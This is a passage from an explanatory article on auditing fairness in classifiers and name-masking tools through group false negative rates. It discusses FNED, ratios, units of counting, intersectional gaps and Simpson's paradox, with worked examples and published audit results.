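| FNED | Sum of the groups' distances from the aggregate FNR | 3 + 27 = 30 points |
| Normalised FNED | FNED divided by the number of groups | 15 points |

Dixon and colleagues introduced the false negative equality difference (FNED):

$$\text{FNED} = \sum_{g \in G} |\text{FNR} - \text{FNR}_g|$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups, $\text{FNR}_g$ is the rate for group $g$, and FNR without a subscript is the aggregate rate. The sum is zero only if every group has the same FNR. In their experiment, the sum fell from 36.73 to 30.73 after they added harmless sentences about the groups to the training data. That comparison is fair because both versions of the classifier were tested on the same identity terms, about fifty in all. The totals mean little on their own, since each extra identity term can only add to the sum.

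Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022) therefore divided FNED by the number of groups in *Behind the Mask*. They inserted thousands of names into 32 sentences from customer service chats and tested three tools that mask personal details. On one list of first names, Google's tool missed 51.2% of names associated with Asian and Pacific Islander people and 18.6% of names associated with White people. The gap is 32.6 points, but the normalised FNED is only 16.3 points. With only two groups, the aggregate rate always lies between the two groups' rates, so FNED equals the gap and the normalised form is half of it.

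With more groups, the relationship changes. Suppose an auditor decides that group A is really nine groups, each with 100 true cases and 10 misses. The filter's decisions haven't changed on a single post, but some of the measures have:

| Measure | Two groups | Ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| Largest pairwise gap | 30 points | 30 points |
| FNED | 30 points | 54 points |
| Normalised FNED | 15 points | 5.4 points |

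Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, argue that a fairness measure shouldn't depend on the number of groups. They criticise the original FNED because it does, and note that many later papers used it exclusively. The normalised form doesn't grow with the number of groups, but it is an average, so nine groups with ordinary rates dilute the effect of one with a bad rate. Czarnowska and colleagues found similar dilution in their experiments and recommend publishing every group's result.

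A simple safeguard is to report the largest difference between a group's rate and the overall rate, as well as the average difference. *In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine tools that remove names from medical records, using names associated with four racial or ethnic groups. For NeuroNER, one of these tools, the groups' recall differed from the overall recall by 4.5 points on average, but by 8.9 points for the furthest group. (The differences in FNR are the same.) GPT-4, which the paper also tested, had an average difference of only 0.1 points.

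### Choosing what to compare a group with

The measures in the table make different comparisons. Czarnowska and colleagues reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and showed that 22 of the 26 measures they collected were versions of three basic comparisons. A *pairwise* comparison compares groups with one another, as the difference and the ratio do. A *background* comparison compares each group with a common reference, which may be all the texts, everyone outside the group, or a privileged group. FNED is a background comparison that uses all the texts as the reference. A *multi-group* comparison uses all the rates at once, as the largest gap does.

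Comparison with the average suits a buyer who has read a product's overall recall and wants to know how far their own group falls short of it. It has a flaw, though, because each group is part of the average. If $s_g$ is group $g$'s share of the true cases, then

$$\text{FNR}_g - \text{FNR} = (1 - s_g) \times (\text{FNR}_g - \text{FNR}_{\text{others}})$$

For group B this gives 0.9 × 30 = 27 points above the average, and for group A it gives 0.1 × (−30) = −3, or 3 points below the average. The larger a group is, the closer its rate must be to the average. If the sizes were reversed, so that the filter missed 40% of 900 posts about B and 10% of 100 posts about A, the aggregate would be 37%. B's rate would then be only 3 points above the average, although the filter would still miss 40% of the posts about B.

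Comparing a group with the average of the other groups keeps its own miss rate from shrinking the difference. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four language models on 325 hateful template sentences, each written about seven groups in turn. For each sentence, they subtracted the average miss rate of the other six groups from the group's own result, then averaged the differences over all the sentences. One model missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about the other groups. The difference would have been 7.1 points if the average had included all seven groups.

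In that test, all seven groups had the same number of sentences. When group sizes differ, an auditor has to decide whether to compute the rate for "everyone else" by pooling all the other posts, which gives larger groups more weight, or by averaging the other groups' rates, which counts each group equally.

Comparing two groups directly is the easiest method to explain, and it is the natural choice when an audit starts from a particular concern, such as whether a tool protects Black patients as well as White ones. With many groups, it produces too many results to read, since ten groups make 45 pairs.

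FNED and the largest gap also discard the direction of a difference. Czarnowska and colleagues tested a model that finds place names, with countries grouped by GDP. Using a measure that kept the sign, they found that the model gave lower confidence scores to the names of the richest countries as places. Readers probably would not have guessed this from the size of the gap alone.

### When a ratio and a difference disagree

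Suppose a second filter misses 1% of the hateful posts about A and 6% of those about B. It is less fair than the first filter by the ratio of the two rates (6 compared with 4), but much fairer by the difference between them (5 percentage points compared with 30). People in group B would probably prefer the second filter despite its higher ratio, because it misses 6 of every 100 hateful posts about them, while the first misses 40.

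The ratio is so large because the lower rate is close to zero. Czarnowska and colleagues warn that ratios exaggerate gaps between two low rates and understate gaps between two high ones. FNRs of 90% and 60% also differ by 30 points, but their ratio is only 1.5.

A ratio also depends on whether the auditor counts misses or successes. The first filter catches 90% of the hateful posts about A and 60% of those about B, a ratio of 1.5. The second catches 99% and 94%, a ratio of 1.05. The second filter looks fairer by the ratio of recalls and the first by the ratio of FNRs, although both ratios describe the same decisions. The choice changes the ratio, but the difference between the two groups' rates stays the same size.

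The problem also arises with real tools. Mansfield and colleagues tested their three on first names associated with Black, Hispanic and White people, choosing names of similar frequency:

| Tool | FNR, Black | FNR, Hispanic | FNR, White | Largest gap | Highest / lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Amazon Comprehend** | 20.0% | 28.4% | 21.3% | 8.4 points | 1.42 |
| **Google Cloud DLP** | 18.1% | 12.4% | 18.5% | 6.1 points | 1.49 |
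| **Microsoft Presidio** | 29.5% | 24.7% | 20.0% | 9.5 points | 1.48 |

Google's tool has the smallest gap in points but, by a hair, the largest ratio. The cause is its low FNR for Hispanic names, which nobody would count as a fault. The three tools also fail different groups most often, which neither summary reveals. (The Black group contains only 20 names, so its rates are the least certain.)

Ratios are most misleading when given without the rates. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* reports that a GPT model missed joy four times as often in African American English tweets as in others, the same ratio as in the invented example. It also gives the mean FNR, 9%. If that is a simple average of the two rates, they were about 4% and 14%, and the gap was about 11 points, compared with 30 in the invented example.

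A ratio is still useful when both rates are tiny and the number of cases is huge. If a tool leaves 0.1% of one group's names readable and 0.4% of another's, the difference is only 0.3 points, but in a release of ten million names from each group it means 30,000 more exposed names in the second group. The ratio shows that names in the second group are four times as likely to be exposed. An auditor who publishes the rates lets readers work out both the difference and the ratio.

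### Mentions, people and documents

For an extractor, an auditor must also decide what to count. For example, a hospital note might name the patient six times, her doctor three times and her brother once, and a tool that masks names might miss one mention of the patient and the only mention of the brother.

| Unit | What counts as a miss | Misses | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | One occurrence of a name still readable | 2 of 10 | 20% |
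| Person | At least one mention of the person still readable | 2 of 3 | 67% |
| Document | At least one name still readable | 1 of 1 | 100% |

For privacy, it is usually best to count misses by person. *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)* (2022), a collection of 1,268 court cases with scoring rules, counts a name as protected only if the tool has masked every mention of it. If a judgment contains someone's name four times and the tool masks only three, anyone can still read the name.

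This rule requires someone to work out which mentions refer to the same person. Exact string matching won't link "John Howard" to "Mr. J. Howard". The benchmark's annotators marked such links by hand and agreed closely (a kappa of 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement). An auditor who skips this step will count one person as two, and may do so more often for groups whose names have several common forms or spellings.

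A stricter rate can be lower than the mention rate for reasons other than repetition. On the benchmark's test cases, Presidio's ordinary recall was about 71%, but it fully masked only 46% of direct identifiers, such as full names and court case numbers, mainly because it missed every case number, which it had not been trained to find. The 71% also counted dates, places and other indirect clues, which are far more numerous, so the missed case numbers had less effect on it.

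Even with people as the unit, there are two ways to average. Pooling all the mentions in the hospital note gives 20%. Averaging the rates for each person (17%, 0% and 100%) gives 39%, because the brother's single mention then counts as much as the patient's six. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (Oh, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines both versions, but it counts the personal details that a language model can still infer after masking, not the names left in the text. In its tests, the two versions never differed by more than 4 points. They may differ more where a few people account for most of the mentions.

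Their results also show that counting names does not capture everything a masked text reveals. One tool fully masked 99.7% of the direct identifiers in a set of court judgments, but a language model could still work out about two thirds of the personal details from the context.

When the test material is a list of names instead of real documents, the auditor can count each name once or weight it by the number of people who bear it. Mehrabi, Gowda and colleagues (2019), in *Man is to Person as Woman is to Location*, did both with 139 years of American baby names. Five tools generally missed more of the female names. When names were weighted by bearers, the gap appeared for every tool and every type of error, so the missed names weren't just rare ones. One tool labeled "Charlotte" a place, though 12,940 American girls received that name in 2018. An unweighted count would give that error no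 more weight than missing a name given to a handful of babies.

Whole documents are the right unit for deciding whether to release a set of records, but they work less well for comparing groups, because one document may name people from several groups. The auditor can assign each hospital note to its patient's group, but the exposed name may be that of the doctor, who may belong to a different group.

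### Partial matches and wrong types

A tool may also mark only part of a name, or too much text. Exact matching counts both as misses, because the marked text must begin and end where the annotator's does. Czarnowska and colleagues used this rule for place names. It is reasonable for a tool that fills a database, where a wrong boundary creates a wrong entry, but too strict for masking. *Bootstrapping Text Anonymization Models with Distant Supervision* (2022) gives the example of a tool that masks "from Winnipeg" when the annotator marked only "Winnipeg". Under exact matching this is a miss, even though the city's name is hidden. The paper therefore counts a partial match as a success if the tool has hidden the entire true item.

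The reverse error, masking too little, is more dangerous. If a tool masks "María del Carmen García" but leaves "López", it has exposed a surname, yet a word-level score would count four of the name's five words as successes. For privacy, it is safer to count any partly masked name as a miss and to report separately how many misses were partial.

The choice of matching rule can affect groups unequally, since longer names have more chances of being matched incompletely. Xiao and colleagues examined first names that are also English words, such as "Faith", "Prince" and "Long". For most tools, recall rose considerably when they gave credit for finding only the last name. A lenient rule would therefore have hidden many cases where the tools missed the first name.

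Sometimes a tool finds a person's name but gives it a type other than person. Mehrabi and colleagues counted these errors separately from names the tool hadn't marked at all, which showed that an apparent improvement in CoreNLP, a widely used language toolkit, was misleading. Version 3.9 left fewer names unmarked than version 3.8. For example, version 3.8 left "June" unmarked, and version 3.9 marked it as a date. But version 3.9 also gave more names the wrong type, with a larger average increase for women's names, and the total number of errors stayed the same.

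Whether an item labeled with the wrong type counts as a miss depends on how the program uses the labels. A program that masks every type of item will hide the name Charlotte even if it labels it as a city. With the same error, a program that masks only people will leave the name readable, and one that builds an index of people will omit it. Accepting wrong types can also produce a good score by luck. On the court cases in *The Text Anonymization Benchmark (TAB)*, a general-purpose tool did well on case numbers only because it marked them as ordinary numbers, and it would have failed if they had contained letters. An auditor should count what the finished program leaves exposed and record wrong types in a separate column.

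### How small gaps grow over a document

A low miss rate per mention can still expose many documents. If a tool misses each mention with probability $p$, independently of the others, the probability that a document with $n$ mentions contains at least one readable name is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose the tool misses 2% of mentions for group A and 5% for group B. With ten mentions per document, at least one name remains in 18% of A's documents and 40% of B's, so a gap of 3 percentage points per mention becomes about 22 percentage points per document.

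| Mentions per document | Exposed, group A | Exposed, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| 10 | 18% | 40% | 22 points |
| 30 | 45% | 79% | 33 points |
| 100 | 87% | 99% | 13 points |

The gap shrinks again in very long documents because the tool then misses at least one mention for almost everyone in both groups. Document length can also create a gap by itself. If the tool misses 2% of mentions for both groups, but A's records contain five mentions each and B's contain twenty, it will expose 10% of A's documents and 33% of B's. People in B are more exposed even though the tool recognises both groups' names equally well.

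These figures assume that each mention is missed independently, which is wrong for repeated names. A tool that misses a name once will often miss it again, because the cause lies in the name. In the tests by Mansfield and colleagues, the tools missed 42% of first names that have another meaning in English and 24% of the rest. Hard passages can also cause a tool to miss several mentions together. The medical notes used by Xiao and colleagues mention each name 2.1 times on average, and two of the notes with the lowest recall contained long medication histories, which offer little context for locating names. Classifier errors can also be correlated. When Wang and Song compared sentences with respelled versions of the same sentences, one model's errors had a correlation of 0.55, whereas independent errors would have a correlation near zero.

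Suppose 4% of A's names and 10% of B's are difficult, and the tool misses each mention of a difficult name half the time but never misses other names. The rates per mention are still 2% and 5%. If all ten mentions in a document belong to one person, nearly every document with a difficult name leaks it. The tool then exposes about 4% of A's documents and 10% of B's, a gap of 6 points instead of 22. Fewer people are exposed, but each exposed person's name remains in the document about five times on average.

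Clustering doesn't always narrow the gap. If A's misses cluster in this way while B's fall independently, the document rates are 4% and 40%, a gap of 36 points. An auditor therefore can't derive a document rate from a mention rate, and should record which person and which document each miss belongs to. These records also help the auditor judge whether a gap could be due to chance, since ten misses of one unusual name are weaker evidence about a group than misses of ten different names.

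## How overall figures hide a group with many misses

The invented filter misses 13% of hateful posts overall but 40% of those about group B, which the overall figure doesn't show. That figure is correct, and the problem isn't due to chance or bad labels. It is an average, and there are several ways an average can look fine while the filter misses many of the hateful posts about one group.

### When a group is small

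The aggregate false negative rate (FNR) weights each group by its number of true cases. If group B has 100 of 1,000 true cases and an FNR of 40%, and the other 900 cases have an FNR of 10%, the aggregate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%.

Accuracy, the share of all texts that the filter handles correctly, dilutes B's misses even further because it also counts harmless posts. Suppose the filter reads 9,000 harmless posts as well and wrongly flags 2% of them. Its 130 misses and 180 false alarms make 310 errors in 10,000 posts, an accuracy of 96.9%. If the developers cut B's FNR from 40% to 10%, accuracy rises only to 97.2%. They would gain slightly more by helping group A, which already has the lower rate:

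| | Now | B's FNR cut to 10% | A's FNR cut to 6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misses, group A | 90 | 90 | 54 |
| Misses, group B | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Aggregate FNR | 13% | 10% | 9.4% |
| Accuracy | 96.9% | 97.2% | 97.3% |
| Gap between A and B | 30 points | 0 points | 34 points |

A team that chooses between the two repairs by accuracy, or even by aggregate FNR, will pick the one for A and widen the gap. (A filter that flagged nothing at all would still be 90% accurate.)

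Buyers often have nothing but a vendor's aggregate figure. They can at least work out how bad things could be for one group, since a group's misses can't outnumber all the misses. If $s_g$ is the group's share of the true cases, then

$$\text{FNR}_g \le \frac{\text{FNR}}{s_g}$$

For group B this gives 13% / 0.1 = 130%, so the aggregate doesn't limit B's FNR. The filter could miss all 100 posts about B and 30 of the 900 about A, and the aggregate would still be 13%. A name-masking tool with an aggregate FNR of 2% could miss up to 20% of the names in a group that supplies 10% of all names, and up to 100% in a group that supplies 2%.

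### When one group among many stands out

Averaging the gaps dilutes them in much the same way. Splitting A into nine equal groups left the largest gap at 30 points but cut the normalised FNED from 15 points to 5.4. In general, suppose that $k$ groups have equal numbers of true cases and that one group's FNR is $d$ points above everyone else's. The aggregate then lies $d/k$ points above the ordinary groups. The outlier is $d(k-1)/k$ points away from it, and each of the $k-1$ ordinary groups is $d/k$ points away. Adding these distances and dividing by $k$ gives

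$$\text{normalised FNED} = \frac{2d(k-1)}{k^2}$$

With $d = 30$, the average gap is 5.4 points for ten groups, about 2.9 for twenty and 1.2 for fifty. The worst group fares just as badly with fifty groups as with ten. An audit of many groups can therefore report a small average gap even when the filter misses 40% of the abuse aimed at one group.

The same 5.4 points can also result from a much milder disparity. If five groups have an FNR of 7.6% and five have 18.4%, the aggregate is again 13% and every group is 5.4 points away from it, but the largest gap between groups is only 10.8 points.

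Publishing the largest distance from the aggregate alongside the average distance lets readers tell these cases apart. With $k$ groups of equal size, the distances above the aggregate add up to the same total as the distances below it, so a single group can account for at most half of the sum of all distances, and its distance is at most $k/2$ times the average. The outlier in the ten-group example reaches that limit, at 27 points, or five times the average of 5.4, while the ratio in the milder example is 1. A ratio near the limit means that one group is the only one on its side of the aggregate.

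### When two gaps cancel

Auditors often compare groups by one attribute at a time, first by race and then by sex. This can overlook an intersectional group, meaning one defined by two or more attributes at once, such as Black women. Suppose a filter has these FNRs, with 250 true cases in each of the four cells:

| | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Black** | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| **White** | 10% | 40% | 25% |
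| **Both races** | 25% | 25% | 25% |

The filter misses four times as much abuse of Black women as of White women or Black men, but comparing results by race alone or by sex alone shows no gap.

Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) named this problem in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. In their example, a classifier flags all Black men and White women and nobody else. If race, sex and the true label are all independent and evenly split, the classifier satisfies equal opportunity for race and sex separately, with an FNR of 50% for both races and both sexes, but its FNR for Black women is 100%. Such a pattern can arise without anyone intending it, and Kearns and colleagues found similar violations after applying standard machine learning methods to real data.

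Their remedy, subgroup fairness, extends the comparison to every group that combinations of the protected attributes can define. The number of groups grows quickly as attributes are added. Kearns and colleagues mention a Facebook policy that protected any group definable by a combination of attributes, and they list eight, from race and sex to serious disability. Even counting only which attributes a definition includes, there are 2⁸ = 256 combinations.

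An auditor doesn't have to inspect all of them one by one. Kearns and colleagues proved that auditing for subgroup fairness is equivalent to a known learning problem, which is to find the rule that best predicts a set of labels when no rule may fit them perfectly. For an FNR audit, this works as follows:

1. Take the true cases only, and label each one "missed" or "caught".
2. Train a second model to predict that label from the protected attributes alone, without showing it the text.
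3. If the model predicts misses better than chance on fresh data, read off the rule it has learned. The rule describes a group that the filter misses unusually often.

In the worst case, no efficient method is guaranteed to find the rule, even for simple combinations of attributes. Kearns and colleagues argue that ordinary learning methods, such as logistic regression, do well enough in practice. But basic logistic regression gives each attribute a separate effect, so it would predict an FNR of 25% for all four cells above. It needs an extra term for the combination of race and sex to tell the cells apart.

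An auditor also has to limit what counts as a group. Kearns and colleagues point out that if an auditor may define a group afterwards as exactly the people a classifier got wrong, then any imperfect classifier is unfair to some group. They therefore search only groups with a reasonably simple description.

Their definition brings back the weighting problem, though. It multiplies a group's distance from the aggregate by how common the group is, and requires the product to stay below a chosen tolerance. For false negatives, the weight is the share of all texts that are true cases about the group. Group B has 100 true cases among 10,000 posts, so its distance of 27 points counts as 0.27. If the filter missed every post about B and still missed 10% of those about A, the aggregate FNR would be 19%, and B's distance of 81 points would count as 0.81. An auditor with a tolerance of one point would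 pass that filter. Weighting is reasonable because a rate based on a handful of cases is unreliable, but an auditor who cares about small groups should also look at the unweighted distances. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) gives a version of subgroup fairness without the weight. It also summarises a 2019 follow-up study in which Kearns and colleagues found that common methods for making classifiers fairer often satisfied the limits for single attributes while substantially violating them for combinations of attributes.

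### When the groups appear in different contexts

Pooling can even reverse a comparison. Suppose another filter detects abuse less reliably in Spanish than in English, and that people attack group A mostly in Spanish and group B mostly in English.

| | Missed, group A | Missed, group B |
|---|---|---|
| **English** | 10 of 200 (5%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |
| **Spanish** | 240 of 800 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) |
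| **Both languages** | 250 of 1,000 (25%) | 160 of 1,000 (16%) |

In each language, the filter misses a larger share of the abuse aimed at B than of the abuse aimed at A. When the languages are pooled, it misses a larger share of the abuse aimed at A, because most of that abuse is in the language that is harder for the filter. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Both comparisons are correct. The pooled rates describe what people experience, and more of the abuse aimed at A stays online. The rates within each language show how the filter handles posts about the two groups in the same language. A developer who saw only the pooled row would conclude that B needs no attention.

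An auditor can remove the effect of differing language mixes from the overall FNRs by applying the same mix to both groups, which is called standardisation. With half the cases in each language, A's FNR would be (5 + 30) / 2 = 17.5% and B's would be (10 + 40) / 2 = 25%. These figures depend on the mix chosen, so the auditor should report it along with the separate rates for each language.

Pooling also concealed gaps in a large set of real hiring data, although the gaps were in selection rates instead of FNRs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. A single vendor, pymetrics, screened all the applicants by having them play online games, and recommended some of them to the employer. American regulators treat a selection rate below four fifths of the most-selected group's rate as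 a warning sign if the difference is also statistically significant.

The vendor passes the test when all positions are pooled. Its algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Bommasani and colleagues also applied the test to each position that had enough applicants of known race. After they corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. The failing positions were popular, receiving about 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. If the algorithms had recommended every group in these positions at the rate of the most-selected group, Black applicants would have received 11,513 more recommendations and Asian applicants 29,320 more.

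Grouping the positions by occupation still hid failures. In management jobs, for instance, the ratio for Black applicants was 0.87, which passes, but about one position in seven failed. In *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026), Bana explains the pattern with a hypothetical model that selects too many members of a group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. The averages would balance, but the group's finance applicants would still be selected too rarely.

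The study does not show that the algorithms rejected suitable people more often in one group, because the researchers had no independent measure of who was suitable. Fewer than half of the applicants reported their race, and screening by games may differ from screening by résumé. Despite these limits, the study shows that pooling data can hide gaps between groups. According to Bommasani and colleagues, New York City's official example of a hiring audit appears to pool data in the same way, across different positions and even different employers.

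### Three name maskers on chat messages

Two older audits of name-masking tools show how much a finer breakdown can change the picture. The earlier one is the customer service test by Mansfield and colleagues. One of their lists of names came from New York City's birth records for 2011 to 2018, which give the baby's sex and the mother's race or ethnicity. This allowed them to break the FNRs down by both at once:

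| Names associated with | Amazon, female | Amazon, male | Google, female | Google, male | Presidio, female | Presidio, male |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Asian and Pacific Islander** | 20.1% | 22.1% | 43.0% | 43.9% | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| **Black** | 30.1% | 27.0% | 62.8% | 47.2% | 34.7% | 29.2% |
| **Hispanic** | 18.4% | 22.2% | 35.7% | 32.2% | 21.3% | 21.1% |
| **White** | 25.7% | 28.2% | 32.9% | 25.2% | 24.8% | 27.4% |
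| **All four** | 23.7% | 25.6% | 39.8% | 33.1% | 25.1% | 25.3% |

Google's tool missed 36.8% of the names overall. It missed 39.8% of female names and 33.1% of male names, a gap of under 7 points. The gap by race was 27 points, with 56.3% of Black names missed and 29.2% of White names. When the names are split by both race and gender, the miss rate ranges from 25.2% for White male names to 62.8% for Black female names, a gap of almost 38 points. The normalised FNED by race was only 8.9 points.

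Presidio's results are close to the cancellation example. Its FNRs for female and male names differ by 0.2 points, so an audit by gender alone would find nothing. But it missed Black female names 5.5 points more often than Black male names, and White female names 2.6 points less often than White male names. Amazon's tool missed female names less often than male names overall, but missed Black female names more often than Black male names. For every tool, Black female names had the highest FNR in the table.

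Only some of these differences are statistically significant. Google's tool missed Black female names significantly more often than White female or White male names. The difference between Black female and Black male names was not significant for any tool, even Google's, where the rates are 15.6 points apart.

Thirteen New York names had no strong link to either gender, and all three tools missed them more often than female or male names (43.3% for Google). This group is too small for firm conclusions, but an audit that recorded only "female" and "male" would have left it out.

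The tools differed in which group's names they missed most often. On the first names from mortgage applications compared earlier, Amazon's tool missed Hispanic names more often than Black or White names, while Google's missed them less often than either. Averaging the three tools gives FNRs of 22.5% for Black names, 21.8% for Hispanic names and 19.9% for White names. The gap between these averages is less than 3 points, but the individual tools had gaps of 6 to 9.5 points. The averages therefore don't measure the risk to people whose names are processed by only one of the tools.

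The ranking of the groups also changed with the list of names. On a second set of mortgage applications, Amazon's tool missed 38.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 25.3% of White names. On the New York list, it missed 21.3% of Asian and Pacific Islander names and 26.9% of White names. An audit that used only one list would have been wrong about which group's names the tool missed more often on the other.

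All these rates are high partly because the sentences contained only first names. When Mansfield and colleagues used the full names of members of Congress, Google's overall FNR fell to 7.3%, but it was 12.1% for Asian and Pacific Islander members (only 16 names) and 6.7% for White and unclassified members.

### Six name recognisers and eight groups

Many masking tools rely on general-purpose programs that find people, places and organisations in text. Mishra, He and Belli (2020) tested such programs in *Assessing Demographic Bias in Named Entity Recognition*, using 123 first names from eight groups, each defined by gender and either race or religion. They put the names into template sentences in every possible combination, producing 217 million sentences. A program succeeded if it marked the name as a person, so labelling Santiago as a place was a miss.

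| Model | Highest FNR | Lowest FNR |
|---|---|---|
| **ConceptNet vectors** | Black female, 29.6% | White male, 3.6% |
| **GloVe vectors** | Hispanic male, 20.6% | White male, 3.0% |
| **ELMo** | Muslim female, 18.7% | Muslim male, 7.4% |
| **CoreNLP** | Black female, 20.6% | White female, 2.8% |
| **spaCy, large** | Black male, 21.7% | White female, 4.2% |
| **spaCy, small** | Black female, 69.6% | White male, 22.7% |

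Five of the six models did best on White names, but four different groups came last, depending on the model. The model that used ConceptNet word vectors had one of the wider gaps, even though the makers of those vectors had adjusted them to remove gender and ethnic bias.

Mishra and colleagues found the least variation in ELMo, which builds its representation of a word from the word's letters. But a breakdown by one attribute would be most misleading for this model. ELMo did best on Muslim men's names and worst on Muslim women's names, which it missed two and a half times as often. Averaged over men and women, the FNR for Muslim names is about 13%, better than the 15% for Hispanic names, and the gap by gender alone is under 4 points, so the difference shows only when the two attributes are combined. With the ConceptNet vectors, the model missed more of the Muslim men's names than the Muslim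 women's.

Mishra and colleagues also repeated the test in lower case, as people often type online. CoreNLP missed 94% to 99% of the names in every group. The gap between groups shrank from about 18 points to 5 because the program found hardly any names, but an auditor who reported only the gap would record this as an improvement.

### Nine tools on hospital notes

The larger audit, by Xiao and colleagues, used material closer to real records. They took 100 hospital discharge notes, removed the names, and filled the gaps from 16 sets of names that differed in gender, race, popularity and the decade in which the names were popular. This produced 16,000 notes with 116,160 mentions of names. Race was compared only among names of medium popularity, so that rare names in one group wouldn't distort the result. The table converts recall to FNR, and gives the average and the largest distance of the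 four racial or ethnic groups from their combined rate:

| Tool | Overall FNR | Average distance by race | Largest distance by race |
|---|---|---|---|
| **flair** | 2.6% | 0.6 points | 1.3 points |
| **Microsoft** | 4.0% | 2.3 points | 3.3 points |
| **NeuroNER** | 5.6% | 4.5 points | 8.9 points |
| **Amazon** | 7.5% | 2.2 points | 3.4 points |
| **Stanza** | 11.9% | 1.6 points | 3.2 points |
| **Google** | 13.1% | 2.5 points | 4.4 points |
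| **Philter** | 20.6% | 0.0 points | 0.0 points |
| **MIST** | 24.9% | 2.2 points | 4.3 points |
| **spaCy** | 37.1% | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |

NeuroNER, with a recall of 0.944, had the third-lowest FNR of the nine tools but by far the largest differences by race, so a hospital that chose it for its recall would have got the most uneven tool. Its largest distance is about twice its average distance, which is the limit for four groups of equal size, so one group's FNR must be far from those of the other three, which are close together. That group is Asian names, for which Xiao and colleagues report very low recall. The distances imply that NeuroNER missed Asian names about 12 percentage points more often than names from the other three groups, on average.

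MIST has the same ratio for the opposite reason, since it did much better on Asian names than on the rest. The three commercial services did better on White and Hispanic names than on Black and Asian ones. Because there are two groups on each side, their largest distances are only 1.4 to 1.8 times the average.

When Xiao and colleagues averaged recall over all nine tools, it was higher for very rare White names than for moderately common Asian names. A name's popularity therefore can't explain the whole difference in recall between the groups.

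Philter, which works mainly with fixed rules, had the most even miss rates across racial groups, but it protected no group very well because it missed about a fifth of the names in each. Most of what it marked wasn't a name.

Averaging over notes also hid differences. On the 20 hardest notes, NeuroNER's average FNR difference between popular, medium and rare names doubled from 2.6 to 5.2 points. Stanza's racial differences fell from 1.6 to 0.7 points on the same notes, while its overall FNR rose from 11.9% to 20.9%. Xiao and colleagues suggest that some differences shrank because the tools did equally badly for everyone.

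Anyone who repeats the audit should correct a slip in the paper. The printed formula for the largest distance is the maximum of $|\text{Recall}(G_i)|$, which would simply give the recall of the best group. The accompanying text describes a difference from the average, and only a difference fits the published values:

$$\max_i \left|\text{Recall}(G_i) - \text{Recall}(G)\right|$$

Here $G_i$ is one group and $G$ is all the groups together.

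Xiao and colleagues later added the June 2023 version of GPT-4 and asked it to list the names in each note. It missed only 2.0% of them, giving it the best overall recall in the study (0.98), and it nearly closed the racial gap. But its average distance was 0.6 points by gender and 0.7 points by decade, both statistically significant and larger than NeuroNER's. With two groups of equal size, an average distance of 0.6 points means FNRs of roughly 1.4% and 2.6%, so GPT-4 missed one gender's names nearly twice as often as the other's.

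### Newer tools

The numbers in these audits are too old to use for choosing a tool in 2026, because developers have since replaced many of the models, often with large language models. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes the earlier evidence of demographic bias in name recognition as coming from tools not built on large language models.

*Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) trained seven models on 1,000 hospital notes and tested them on notes with British, Australian and Canadian identifiers. Every model had its lowest recall on the British notes. ClinicalBERT's recall was 0.96 for British notes and 0.99 for the other two, so its FNR was about four times as high for British notes (4% compared with 1%). This ratio is imprecise because a recall rounded to 0.99 can mean an FNR anywhere between 0.5% and 1.5%.

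The paper also compares recall for women's and men's names and highlights differences above 0.05. That cut-off is loose for accurate models. If a tool missed 2% of men's names and 6% of women's, the difference of 0.04 would not be highlighted, even though the tool would expose women's names three times as often as men's.

An overall leak rate can also hide a group with many misses in redacted police reports. The first version of bc2, the race-blind charging tool, leaked information about race in 30.0% of cases, according to Walia and colleagues. Among other things, it missed abbreviations such as "B/M" and foreign-language text that could reveal someone's ethnicity. The developers revised its instructions to cover both. If 1% of cases contained foreign-language text and the tool leaked in every one, these leaks would add at most one percentage point to the overall rate, even though the tool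 would protect none of the people concerned.

### An average from Meta

Content moderation now raises the same question, whether an overall figure hides a group with many misses, on a far larger scale. In November 2026, Meta defended its AI moderators in a statement quoted in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The company said that in its latest tests the systems made "on average" 13% fewer mistakes than humans when enforcing its rules, and found 10% more actual violations. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* reports that language models had already taken over about half of the requests for human review in 2025, and that Meta planned to exceed 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026.

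Neither percentage is an FNR, because the statement doesn't say how many violations there were to find. Nor does it break the results down by language or by the group under attack. An invented example shows how much room this leaves. Suppose there are 900 violations in English and 100 in a smaller language, and human moderators find 70% of both:

| | Humans find | AI finds | Humans' FNR | AI's FNR |
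|---|---|---|---|---|
| **English** | 630 of 900 | 720 of 900 | 30% | 20% |
| **Smaller language** | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 30% | 50% |
| **Both** | 700 of 1,000 | 770 of 1,000 | 30% | 23% |

The AI finds 10% more violations in total, yet people who use the smaller language see far more abuse than before.

A system that can process many languages may still catch less abuse in some of them than in others. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that its new systems cover the languages spoken by 98% of people online, up from around 80 languages. The same page gives test results for scams, sexual solicitation and impersonation, but no figures for individual languages. Employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English.

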